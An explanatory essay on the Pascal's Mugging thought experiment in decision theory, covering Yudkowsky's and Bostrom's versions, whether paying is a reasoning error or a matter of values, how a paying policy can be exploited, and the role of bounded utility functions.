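# Pascal's Mugging: whether paying is a reasoning error or a question of values, and what exploitability shows

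## Pascal's Mugging and the two verdicts on it

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and values should guide its choices. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and, without offering any evidence, promises something enormously good if he gets it or threatens something enormously bad if he does not. His story is almost certainly false, but the stakes are so large that, on the standard way of weighing uncertain outcomes, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth seems to make paying the better choice. Few people who hear the story feel inclined to pay, and the dispute is over whether the reasoning for paying contains a mistake.

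The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that one should wager on God because eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance of it above zero outweighs any earthly loss. Everything the mugger mentions is finite, so replies to the Wager that depend on the oddities of infinite quantities don't apply to the mugging.

### The threat version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In his version, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The Matrix here is our own world, which is supposed to be a computer simulation run by someone the mugger can contact.

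The number is written in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, where one arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many levels high. A fourth arrow makes the same kind of jump again and takes one more character to write.

The problem arises because the mugger can raise the stakes enormously while barely lowering the agent's *credence* in the threat, meaning the probability the agent assigns to it. Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that sets its credences by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Before seeing any evidence, such an agent bases its credence in a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that would produce what the hypothesis describes, and each extra bit of program halves the credence. Magic powers from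 outside the Matrix require a long program, so the mugger's story starts with a very low credence. But raising the number of victims to 3^^^^3 hardly lengthens the program.

Yudkowsky's example is a fraction written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives roughly 3^^^^3. Even a tower of only four threes, which is far smaller, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the fraction would remove only a few million of them.

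His practical worry was that an AI that simply ran the calculation would have no separate sense of the ridiculous to overrule it. A person, he thought, would probably laugh and assume the mugger was a philosopher trying to make quick money.

### The offer version

In the short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer and specified the probabilities and payoffs. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, finds that he has forgotten his gun, and offers to bring back double the value of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, even when the mugger offers ten times the value. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's value.

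Pascal, whose wallet holds 10 livres, has a good answer to this. He says there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that he will see 100 livres tomorrow, but the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower because he doubts that the man has that much money. His credence drops as the prize grows, so the mugger has not yet persuaded him to hand over the wallet.

The mugger then announces that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to deliver any finite amount of good. Pascal puts his credence in these powers at one in a quadrillion. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

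To see why this answer costs him his wallet, one needs two more terms. A *utility function* is a numerical scale of how good outcomes are for an agent, used to weigh gambles. Pascal's scale counts happy days of life, and 2,000 of them are exactly twice as good as 1,000. It is *unbounded*, meaning that utilities on it can exceed any number, although each single outcome still has a finite value. A *bounded* utility function never passes some fixed ceiling or floor. It may go on rising for ever, by smaller and smaller steps, without reaching the ceiling. (If Pascal's scale had a ceiling anywhere below 10 quadrillion, this mugger would have nothing large enough to offer him.)

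The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

Bostrom's Pascal accepts the theory, and the rest is arithmetic. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, at one chance in 10 quadrillion, would be worth exactly 1 Util, a fair swap. The mugger feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion:

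1/(10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion = 100 Utils, against a wallet worth 1.

The surplus is 99 Utils. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The word "any" matters because it commits Pascal to a single credence for every promise. When the prize was money, he lowered his credence as the offers rose. Now the mugger can choose the promise after hearing the odds, and some finite number of happy days will be enough to beat whatever odds Pascal names.

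Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal himself, while Yudkowsky's threatens strangers, so a thoroughly selfish person could dismiss the threat and still accept the offer.

### Two verdicts

One verdict is that the payer has made an error. Yudkowsky later said that he invented the term "Pascal's Mugging" to illustrate something he thought was a fallacy. In 2007 he was just as unwilling to pay but much less sure why. He wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that he would sooner question his "grasp of 'rationality'" than give the mugger five dollars. He asked whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make", ignored sufficiently small probabilities, or was unhappy with any plan that would most probably end in a loss. He also asked whether he was the one in the wrong, and ended by saying that he had no satisfactory resolution.

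The essayist Gwern is also more confident that there is an error than about where it lies. Gwern writes that something has "obviously" gone wrong, because the mugger can repeat the deal until the agent is broke, which looks like a Dutch book or a money pump, an arrangement of bets or trades that leaves a person worse off whatever happens. That comparison is open to challenge, since the mugger just might deliver. Yet the agent followed the procedure exactly as taught, so Gwern has to ask what the mistake was.

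The opposing verdict is that paying is correct for an agent with certain values and beliefs. If someone values happy days as Pascal does, and his evidence supports a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, then paying has the higher expected value, 100 against 1, and he should pay. The choice looks bizarre to the rest of us because his values or his beliefs about the world are unlike ours. This claim is conditional, so someone can accept it and still refuse to pay a mugger because his own values or credences differ from Pascal's. Bostrom adds no commentary to the dialogue, and a reader can take it as a demonstration that Pascal should pay or as a reduction to absurdity.

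The verdict in favour of paying has some initial advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that normative decision theory offers a minimal account of rationality. It is a theory of whether an agent's attitudes cohere, and it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Someone who argues that Pascal is irrational to pay must therefore find an incoherence in his attitudes or defend a richer standard of rationality.

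### Beliefs, values and the rule that combines them

Expected utility theory has three components: a probability function, a utility function, and a norm for combining them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every challenge to the theory amounts to rejecting one or more of these. Similarly, a critic of the payer in Pascal's Mugging could fault his beliefs, his values, or the rule he uses to combine them into a decision.

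Beliefs can be faulty because they are incoherent, as when someone thinks a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. Pascal avoids this error, since he gives a lower credence to the claim that the mugger has the powers and will use them than to the claim that he has them at all. A more promising objection is that Pascal's credences fit the evidence badly, which is possible even if they are coherent.

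Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the dialogue from the question about "any promise" onwards. Their Pascal is reluctant to name a single credence in advance because a wild enough promise might make him lower it, and their mugger concedes that he could legitimately do so. This shows a gap in Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies a credence formed before the promise by a prize named afterwards.

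Pascal then tries a sliding scale. His credence that the mugger would deliver x days of bliss, if he promised them, is 1 divided by 10^6 × (x + 1,000). On that scale, the expected gain from any one promise stays below a millionth of a day, however large x is. But Pascal has guessed that the chance of a promise of exactly x days is 1 in 2^x, so the mugger introduces a Boss, who assures Pascal that if the mugger promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently make the same promise. Each very large promise that Pascal considers possible then adds about a millionth of a day to his total expected gain, and because there are infinitely many such promises, the total is infinite. It remains infinite even when Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the Boss is so implausible.

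Pascal can make his credences fall faster still, so that the total shrinks to almost nothing. But the mugger asks what reason he has for the new scale, other than wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal has no good answer. The question is fair, because credences should be based on evidence. A person who picks them to get the decision he wants is making an error of belief, even if the decision is a good one.

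Yudkowsky had the same misgiving about a fix of his own, which was to lower the credence of any hypothesis that requires a great deal of computation. This would deal with the 3^^^^3 victims, but he called it a hack and asked whether it was *true*, since the same penalty would favour the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. A reply that blames the payer's beliefs needs a reason that would also persuade someone with no money at stake. Hiller and Hasan think they have one. They argue that Pascal considers the remote chance of a vast reward for paying but overlooks equally remote chances of a vast reward for refusing. On their account, neither his values nor his decision rule is at fault.

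Having a false belief is also different from reasoning badly. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) describes a man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. Similarly, a payer may lose his wallet to a liar without having reasoned badly, and a refuser who met a real Operator of the Seventh Dimension would have had excellent reason to pay.

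There is a deeper disagreement about values. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In the same passage, which *The destruction of the world* (2011) reproduces, he added that it is just as reasonable to prefer what one admits is a lesser good for oneself to a greater one. A follower of Hume therefore holds that values can be inconsistent with each other but not mistaken. The standard example of inconsistency is a circle of preferences. Someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up where he started with less money. Pascal's preferences about happy days contain no such circle, since he always prefers more days to fewer. It is harder to say whether an unbounded scale of value remains coherent for gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, but the mugger offers only one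 prize.

Parfit thought that desires could be irrational in their own right. His best-known example, summarised in Hauke's *Against Subjectivism*, is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. His preferences need not be inconsistent, but they still seem crazy.

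Sharon Street, who defends the man, distinguishes a reading of the example on which his preferences change at midnight, so that his earlier and later selves have conflicting preferences. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)*, a reply to her, accepts that such changes complicate the case. On that reading, a follower of Hume can attribute the problem to this conflict over time without admitting that any of the man's values are mistaken.

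If values can be mistaken, Pascal's may be, provided that nobody ought to treat the total value of extra happy days as growing without limit. But the refuser's values may be mistaken too. In the threat version, a person whose concern for the victims levels off at some large number hardly cares whether the mugger kills that many people or vastly more, and that looks at least as much like a defect as anything in Pascal's values.

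The remaining possibility is that the fault lies in the rule of maximising expected utility, since an agent with sound credences and sound values might still combine them badly. One old defence of the rule is that people who follow it fare better in the long run, but this gives it little support here. A man who met Bostrom's mugger every day, with an independent one-in-10-quadrillion chance each time, would wait about 27 trillion years on average for his first payout. The more serious defence rests on a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses *as if* maximising expected utility. One such axiom rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A critic of the rule has to reject at least one of the axioms. Some critics favour probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps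 small probabilities but lets agents differ in how readily they trade a chance of something good against a risk of something bad.

To show that the rule is wrong, a critic needs either a case in which following it defeats the agent's own ends, or a judgement about a particular case that the critic trusts more than the axiom it contradicts. Yudkowsky's refusal to pay five dollars is at least the start of such a judgement.

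The line between a person's values and his decision rule is less firm than this suggests. Some decision theorists hold that a person's preferences, including those among gambles, define his utility function. On their view, a man who shares Pascal's credences and obeys the axioms but refuses the mugger cannot value happy days as Pascal does, because valuing them that way just means being willing to take such gambles. Others think that utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, which a person might discover by introspection. On their view, the same man could value happy days as Pascal does and still reject the rule.

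A refuser might also try to stay within the rule by counting falling for a con as a harm in itself. But if his scale of value is unbounded, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh any harm of fixed size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general worry that, with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any preference can pass as rational.

The charge that anyone could exploit the payer is appealing partly because the critic doesn't have to know in advance whether the payer's beliefs, values or decision rule is at fault. If his way of deciding leaves him worse off by his own standards, something in the combination of the three has failed.

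## How anyone can exploit a policy of paying, and whether the payer loses by it

Someone who pays a mugger once and never again loses only one wallet, so the charge of exploitability has little force against them. It has more force against a *policy*, a rule fixed in advance for responding to every mugger. A payer's policy is to pay on hearing the mugger's claim, and a refuser's policy is not to pay.

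### The magic sentence

Call any wording a *magic sentence* if, once someone has spoken it, the payer's own calculation favours paying. For Bostrom's Pascal, the promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is one. The case against being a payer then has five premises:

1. A magic sentence costs nothing to say.
2. Anyone can say it, since it works without evidence and without any power to keep the promise.
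3. It works again tomorrow, whether the same person says it or a new one.
4. The speaker can raise the demand from a wallet to a life's work, provided he raises the promise to match.
5. It is irrational to have a policy that puts one's possessions and actions at the disposal of anyone who says one sentence.

If all five claims are true, it is irrational to be a payer. The first four describe the payer's situation, and the fifth is needed to conclude from them that he is irrational, so a defender of paying will mostly want to deny the fifth. But the first four are open to question too.

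A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that if you give this mugger ten dollars, anyone in the world can take ten more from you by the same reasoning, as often as they like. Trusting shifty-looking strangers less doesn't prevent this, because they can make larger promises. Suppose the next mugger looks so dishonest that Pascal's credence falls from one in 10 quadrillion to one in 100 quintillion. This mugger must promise more than 100 quintillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, but he can just as easily promise a sextillion.

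The trick can also work repeatedly, because the payer may be unable to tell whether the mugger kept his promise. A man who takes a dollar and promises a billion next week would have trouble repeating the offer once the week had passed. But Bostrom's mugger promises extra days of life, and nobody can easily tell the next morning whether his life has become longer. In Yudkowsky's version, the mugger threatens people outside the payer's world, so after paying, the payer sees the same thing whether or not the mugger was honest. Even when people do learn to distrust one mugger, a new one has no record of broken promises.

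As for the size of the demand, Gwern observes in *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* that the mugger can ask for essentially anything and get it. He could tell the agent to spread his new cult, to spend the rest of his life searching the Bible statistically for messages from God, or to help bomb some buildings. Vipul Razdan sets out the arithmetic in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on the design of AI agents. Suppose that some act would leave the agent worse off by D. A stranger promises him a reward of R for doing it, and the agent's credence that the stranger will deliver is p. Then

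expected utility of the act = p × R − D,

which is positive whenever R is larger than D/p. If Pascal's credence is one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger wants 20 years of his happy life (about 7,300 days), any promise above 73 quintillion days will do.

The formula works for the mugger only if p, the payer's credence, stays fixed as the promised reward R grows, or at least falls more slowly than R grows. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal was reluctant to assume this. If the payer's credence falls fast enough, there may be no magic sentence for him, in which case the argument doesn't apply to him.

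Suppose that everyone pays, and that muggers use threats to demand lifelong service. When two people meet, each has a reason to finish his threat first, and if they finish together, the one who named the larger number wins. People would therefore learn the most compact notations for enormous numbers. With a powerful radio transmitter, they could also threaten anyone who picks up the signal, including distant civilisations. If just one person refused to pay, he could ignore all the threats and have everyone else working for him.

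No mugger can win this race permanently unless he keeps his payers from hearing from anyone else. Nothing in a payer's reasoning makes him loyal to the first mugger, so he will switch as soon as someone else names a sufficiently larger number.

### "Good news"

Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the bargain he has just struck. Arnauld warns him that a notorious gang is playing the same trick on everyone who reasons like him, and that he is going to lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal answers that this is "good news", because it means even more expected utility for him.

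Arnauld asks Pascal whether he would still accept such deals if he planned ahead, and Pascal says he would. He doesn't expect his utility function to change overnight, and if he updates his credences correctly on how each mugger looks, his best plan today is to accept every offer that will seem good tomorrow. So his later choices agree with his plans, unlike those of a dieter who resolves at breakfast not to eat cake and then orders it at dinner. Arnauld goes on to ask what happens if Pascal makes mistakes in updating, which complicates the plan.

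It helps to see what the good news amounts to. Suppose that 10,000 muggers make Pascal the offer in *Pascal’s Mugging*, one after another, and that he pays them all. The wallets cost him 10,000 happy days, a little over 27 years. In expectation he gets back a hundred times as much:

10,000 × 1/(10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion = 1,000,000 Utils, against a cost of 10,000.

That is an expected surplus of 990,000 days. But if each mugger's honesty is independent of the others', the chance that even one of them keeps his word is only about 1 in a trillion. Pascal will almost certainly lose 10,000 days of happiness, or 27 years, and get nothing in return. If a mugger does keep his word, Pascal gains at least 1,000 quadrillion days, less what he paid. The expected surplus is the average of these two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and in neither of them does he gain anything close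 to a million days.

Independence is also a generous assumption. Much of Pascal's doubt is presumably about whether there is a Seventh Dimension at all, and that doubt applies to every mugger alike. Suppose there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the Seventh Dimension exists and, if it does, each mugger independently has a 1-in-10 chance of being an Operator who will deliver. Pascal's credence in each mugger is still one in 10 quadrillion, but the chance that any of the 10,000 delivers is about one in a quadrillion, a thousand times lower than if their claims were fully independent.

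The expected return is still a million Utils. If the Seventh Dimension exists, about 1,000 of the muggers are honest instead of one, and the larger prize exactly makes up for the smaller chance. A person who cares only about expected utility will therefore be indifferent between the two situations, but anyone who cares about the chance of winning something will not.

One defense of taking long shots is that a win becomes likely over enough plays. *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* describes a casino where someone who wants paperclips can pay 10 of them to roll a die, with a minute chance of rolling a 1 and winning 3^^^^3 paperclips. If the player expects to live for a googolplex years (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), playing a few times a year is sensible because he will very probably win at least once. With a normal lifespan, playing still makes sense if a googolplex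 other players want the same thing, since at least one of them will very probably win the paperclips they all want.

The defence does little for Pascal. Even if all eight billion people alive paid a different mugger every day, and the muggers' honesty were independent, the first honest one would turn up after about 340 years on average. That might give some comfort to an altruist who counts everybody's happy days equally, but not to a selfish payer. If every mugger's promise depends on whether the Seventh Dimension exists, the altruist has no such comfort either, because no number of payments can raise the chance of a win above one in a quadrillion. Another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* made the general point that if the game may be unwinnable, a person could play for ever and still lose.

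### Sure loss, almost certain loss and loss of control

People who say Pascal is being exploited may mean at least three different things: that he is sure to lose, that he is almost certain to lose, or that somebody else has gained control over what he does.

In the strict sense, which the philosopher Adam Bales uses in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, an agent is exploitable if someone could offer them a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something they value. This must be a net loss, counting what the agent gets in return. Otherwise anyone who buys a loaf of bread would be exploitable, since they certainly give up something they value, as Pascal does when he hands over his wallet.

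A Dutch book is an example of such a loss. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and also 0.6 that it will land tails. She considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and the same for one that pays a dollar on tails. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Only one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents however the coin lands.

Nothing like this happens to Pascal, even after 10,000 payments. One of the muggers might be honest, in which case Pascal comes out ahead by an enormous margin. He pays only because he believes this is possible, and he would refuse if he were certain that every mugger would break his promise.

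The common description of the repeated mugging as a Dutch book or a money pump is therefore too strong. Gwern applies it on the ground that the deal leaves the agent "worse off than he could have been". But that is true of anyone who has ever lost a bet. A commenter on the LessWrong post goes further and argues that one must give zero probability to anybody's power to produce arbitrary amounts of utility, or else "get money-pumped, and lose". The threatened loss would be extremely probable, but it would not be sure, and only a sure loss would make this a money pump. (Some proofs do derive a sure loss from unbounded utility, but they need infinitely many bets or prizes, and Pascal's muggers never offer him that.)

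The confusion is easy to make because the mugger, who knows he is lying, is sure to profit. The bookmaker in the coin example is also sure to profit, but he needs to know only the woman's credences, and she could have worked out from them that she would lose. A stable hand who knows that the favourite is lame can take money from a careful bettor who has made no mistake in reasoning. Pascal's position is more like the bettor's than the woman's, because the mugger profits from knowing something that Pascal doesn't.

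Pascal's policy of paying is, however, almost certain to lose him money. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a payer who owned all the money in the world and paid ten dollars at a time, with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a reward at each payment. The commenter calculated that even this payer would have a 94.08 per cent chance of running out of money before getting a reward, which is right if all the money in the world is about 610 trillion dollars. At Bostrom's odds, which are ten times worse, the chance would be over 99 per cent.

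A more practical version of the objection in the same discussion is that a payer is far more likely to starve after giving his money to charlatans than to meet an honest mugger, and once he has starved he can't deal with an honest one. This is a reason to be careful about which muggers he pays, but not to refuse them all, because if he never pays, he also gains nothing from an honest mugger.

The objection that the payer loses control is different, because it has little to do with the payer's money. In *An offer you can't refuse*, an honours thesis at the University of Sydney, Adam Chalmers argues that a malicious person can reorder the preferences of someone who follows standard decision theory. Given any two options, the exploiter attaches a large enough promise to the one he wants the agent to choose, and the agent then prefers it. Razdan makes much the same complaint, saying that a decision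 theory should help an agent achieve its own goals and not make it "a puppet of another's desires".

Razdan adds that anyone who can do this systematically has in effect rewritten the agent's utility function. That seems to go too far. Pascal's ranking of *outcomes* is the same before and after he meets the mugger: he still thinks two happy days are twice as good as one. The mugger has changed Pascal's ranking of *actions* by changing what Pascal thinks might follow from them. An employer does this too when she offers someone a wage to get up at six. The employee still prefers lying in bed, other things being equal, and nobody would say the employer has given him new values.

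Still, the employer has to pay what she promises, or people will stop getting up for her. This limits both what she can offer and what she can ask in return, whereas the mugger has no such limits.

Patrick Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, attributes the weakness to *fanaticism*, the view that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than any sure good if the prize is large enough, though still finite. He thinks fanatics are prone to being swindled, because a swindler only has to make the lie "big enough", and he calls this vulnerability embarrassing. He proposes letting people ignore outlandish possibilities, such as magic, that fit only theories of the world they scarcely believe, but he doesn't claim this would make anyone immune to exploitation.

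Kaczmarek illustrates this with a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, in return for the speaker's pocket change. The offer involves no magic, and Kaczmarek would pay, but the warlord may be lying and may dump the medicine in the sea whatever the weather. Anyone who acts on another person's word runs this kind of risk, so you aren't irrational merely because a liar could take advantage of you. If the payer has a special problem, it is that a liar can always make up for a less believable story by promising more.

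### By whose standard?

Pascal is therefore almost certain to lose, and anyone can direct what he does. The remaining question is whether either fact is a defect by his own standard or only by an observer's.

One way to find out whether the payer loses by his policy is to tell him how it is being exploited. In the coin example, the bookmaker's scheme works only if the woman doesn't consider the two tickets together. Once she does, she sees, without learning anything new about the coin, that she is paying $1.20 for a dollar. Since she prefers more money to less, she has every reason to withdraw. Russell's Arnauld likewise tells Pascal about the gang and how they operate, but Pascal is delighted. If Arnauld added that Pascal will almost certainly lose 27 years of happiness, Pascal could reply that he had already worked that out. There seems to be no fact about his own attitudes that would make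 him want to stop if he noticed it.

Parfit called a theory *indirectly self-defeating* if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well than they otherwise would have. But expected utility theory gives Pascal the aim of maximizing expected utility, and paying 10,000 muggers achieves that aim better than refusing them. An observer may fairly object that the aim is absurd, but this doesn't show that Pascal is failing to achieve it.

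The best case on the other side starts from Pascal's more basic desire for happy days. He will experience only the days he actually gets, whatever their expected number. Presumably he chose to maximise expected utility as a means of getting more of what he cares about, but the rule has led him to a policy of paying every mugger, which is almost certain to leave him with less of it.

This is persuasive, but if the fault in paying were only that the payer will probably lose, buying insurance would be a mistake too. Most householders who insure against fire never have one, so they lose money by insuring. Someone who wanted only to be more likely than not to gain would never insure, and would accept a 51 per cent chance of one extra happy day along with a 49 per cent chance of dying tomorrow. Hardly anybody chooses like that. We let a large enough gain or loss outweigh a more probable but smaller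 one, as Pascal does.

The critic can answer that a sensible person may act on a chance of 1 in 1,000 but disregard a chance of 1 in a trillion, because the second is so much smaller. This is a respectable position, but it uses a different decision rule from Pascal's, either probability discounting or something close to it. Pascal never accepted that rule, so he doesn't break his own standards by ignoring it.

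The argument so far favours the payer, at least if he is Bostrom's Pascal, a committed maximiser of expected utility who doesn't believe in risk aversion. Real people are rarely so committed. Most people who maximise expected utility accept the rule because it gives sensible answers about insurance, lotteries and medical treatment, and they would give it up if it gave bad enough answers elsewhere. For them, the prospect of losing 27 years to a queue of liars may be evidence against the rule. If a person's standard includes his confident judgements about cases as well as the rule he usually follows, a policy of paying can be a defect by his own standard, even though it involves no sure loss.

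People are divided in a similar way over the loss of control. Suppose the payer loves his children, is halfway through writing a book, and has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. Each of these matters to him by a finite amount, so a mugger who claims large enough stakes can get him to sacrifice any of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* wrote that if he let such threats govern his decisions, anyone could "yank my chain", and that once word got around, the world would "no longer contain acceptable outcomes".

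The payer may accept this description and see nothing wrong with it. If the stakes really are as large as he thinks, his children and his book ought to give way, just as most people would miss a friend's house move to save a stranger from drowning. But he can't say that he will ever get back to them. A rescuer goes home when the emergency is over, while the payer's emergencies continue for as long as anyone keeps bringing him claims of such stakes. He would still care about his children and his book, and he might act on that whenever he was left alone. Probably few parents would endorse such a life in advance, but one who did would not be contradicting himself.

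Russell's Pascal can welcome more muggers because each makes him an offer, but by his own arithmetic he clearly loses when a mugger makes a threat instead. Suppose a mugger threatens to take away 1,000 quadrillion happy days, Pascal's credence in the threat is again one in 10 quadrillion, and paying is certain to avert the harm. The threat lowers his expected utility by 100 Utils, and he regains the 100 by handing over a wallet worth 1. He is right to pay, given his values and beliefs, but he ends up 1 Util worse off than if he had met no mugger.

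If 10,000 muggers threaten Pascal in this way, he loses 10,000 Utils with no expected gain of a million to offset the loss, so learning of such a gang would be bad news for him. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* starts from the idea that the threat version disappears for anyone who commits in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Whether this commitment would keep muggers away depends on how they pick their victims. But if his willingness to pay attracts them, Pascal has a reason, by his own measure of happy days, to wish he had a reputation for refusing.

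## How the answer depends on the utility function

Pascal can defend his policy of paying on the grounds that he values happy days without limit. If a critic calls this a foolish way to value them, he can reply that decision theory takes a person's values as given and covers only how to pursue them. This is the best case for paying, and it is summed up by Yudkowsky's remark, about his own love of life, that the utility function "is not up for grabs".

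The case is more persuasive when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a woman thinks every death is equally bad, however many there are, and a mugger threatens so many people that a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of their deaths is worse, by her values, than losing five dollars. Then she ought to pay. She could avoid this conclusion by deciding to care less about deaths after the first few billion, but those people would still die if the threat were real, and she would have changed her goal to avoid paying.

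Yudkowsky wants to refuse the mugger without putting a limit on the value of life, so he has to look for the error in the payer's credences.

### Two agents who share every belief

Suppose that Pascal's sister, Jacqueline, meets Bostrom's mugger the day after her brother does, and that they agree about everything except how much happy days are worth. Both put the chance that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion, both have a wallet worth one happy day, and both maximise expected utility.

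Pascal counts every day equally. Jacqueline counts the first extra day as 1 Util and each later day as worth a millionth less than the one before it. She always prefers more days to fewer, but her total never reaches 1 million Utils, because the infinite series adds up to exactly that:

1 + (1 − 1/1,000,000) + (1 − 1/1,000,000)² + … = 1,000,000.

The two would be hard to tell apart over an ordinary lifetime. Thirty thousand days, or about 82 years, are worth 30,000 Utils to him and about 29,550 to her. But the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days are worth 1,000 quadrillion Utils to him and slightly less than 1 million to her. He pays because his expected gain is 100 Utils, while she refuses because hers is less than one ten-billionth of a Util.

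More generally, let B be the ceiling on what an agent could gain, p her credence that the mugger will deliver, and c the cost of paying. No promise can have an expected value above p × B, so she refuses every offer if

p × B ≤ c.

If the two sides are equal, a promise worth the full B would leave her indifferent, but no promise is worth quite that much on a scale like Jacqueline's. With Bostrom's credence and a cost of 1, her ceiling can be as high as 10 quadrillion Utils and she would still have no reason to pay. The formula doesn't apply to Pascal because his utility has no upper bound.

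Pascal and Jacqueline have the same credence and both maximise expected utility, so a fault in the credence or the rule would count against both of them. A critic who thinks that she reasoned well and he reasoned badly can therefore object only to his values. That objection may be right, since one person's values can be worse than another's, but it isn't an objection to his reasoning.

Jacqueline's ceiling would not protect her from Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens harm. For that she needs a floor, a limit to how bad things can get, and floors are harder to believe in. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are sceptical of ceilings for many kinds of good and especially of floors. They write that additional years of bad life do not seem to diminish in badness.

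### What a refusal shows about values

The example stipulates what Pascal and Jacqueline value. With real people we have to find out, and one way is to ask which gambles they would take. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of utility on such choices. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out the four axioms of the standard version:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
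- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. As a commenter on *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* points out, the theorem tells us that such a function exists, without telling us whether it has a bound. That is correct for gambles with finitely many possible prizes, like the mugger's. (Kosonen says that the axioms do imply a bound, but this depends on applying them to gambles with infinitely many prizes.)

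To measure what x happy days are worth to someone, let one extra day count as 1 Util and no extra days as 0. Offer him a choice between one day for certain and a chance q of x days, and adjust q until he doesn't mind which he gets. The two options then have the same expected utility, so

q × u(x) = 1, and therefore u(x) = 1/q.

If a 1-in-500 chance of 1,000 days is exactly as good to him as one day for certain, then 1,000 days are worth 500 Utils to him.

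Now suppose a man tells us that he would refuse Bostrom's mugger whatever the promise, and that his credence would stay at one in 10 quadrillion throughout. He is saying that, for every number of days x, one day for certain is at least as good as a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of x days. So, for every x,

1/(10 quadrillion) × u(x) ≤ 1, and therefore u(x) ≤ 10 quadrillion.

His utility function has a ceiling, even if he insists that he values happy days without limit. This reverses Jacqueline's calculation. For any other fixed credence p and cost c, the ceiling is at most c/p by the same argument. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that, for anyone who maximises expected value, value has no upper limit if and only if, for every sure payoff and every probability above zero, there is a finite payoff large enough that getting it with that probability is better than the sure payoff.

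This helps Pascal's defenders. If someone who refuses to pay obeys the axioms and has the same fixed credence as Pascal, they can't easily accuse him of an error while claiming to share his values.

But the derivation also creates a problem for them. If "his utility function is unbounded" merely summarises the gambles Pascal would take, it can't justify his taking them, because the justification would be circular. Beckstead and Thomas note that to explain someone's caution by saying that value is bounded, we need facts about how *much* better some outcomes are than others. We need the same kind of facts to explain Pascal's boldness.

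Anyone who appeals to such facts must then defend multiplying value by probability, since that rule no longer holds by definition. A critic could accept that more happy days can add good without limit and still want a limit on the utility function used to evaluate gambles over them.

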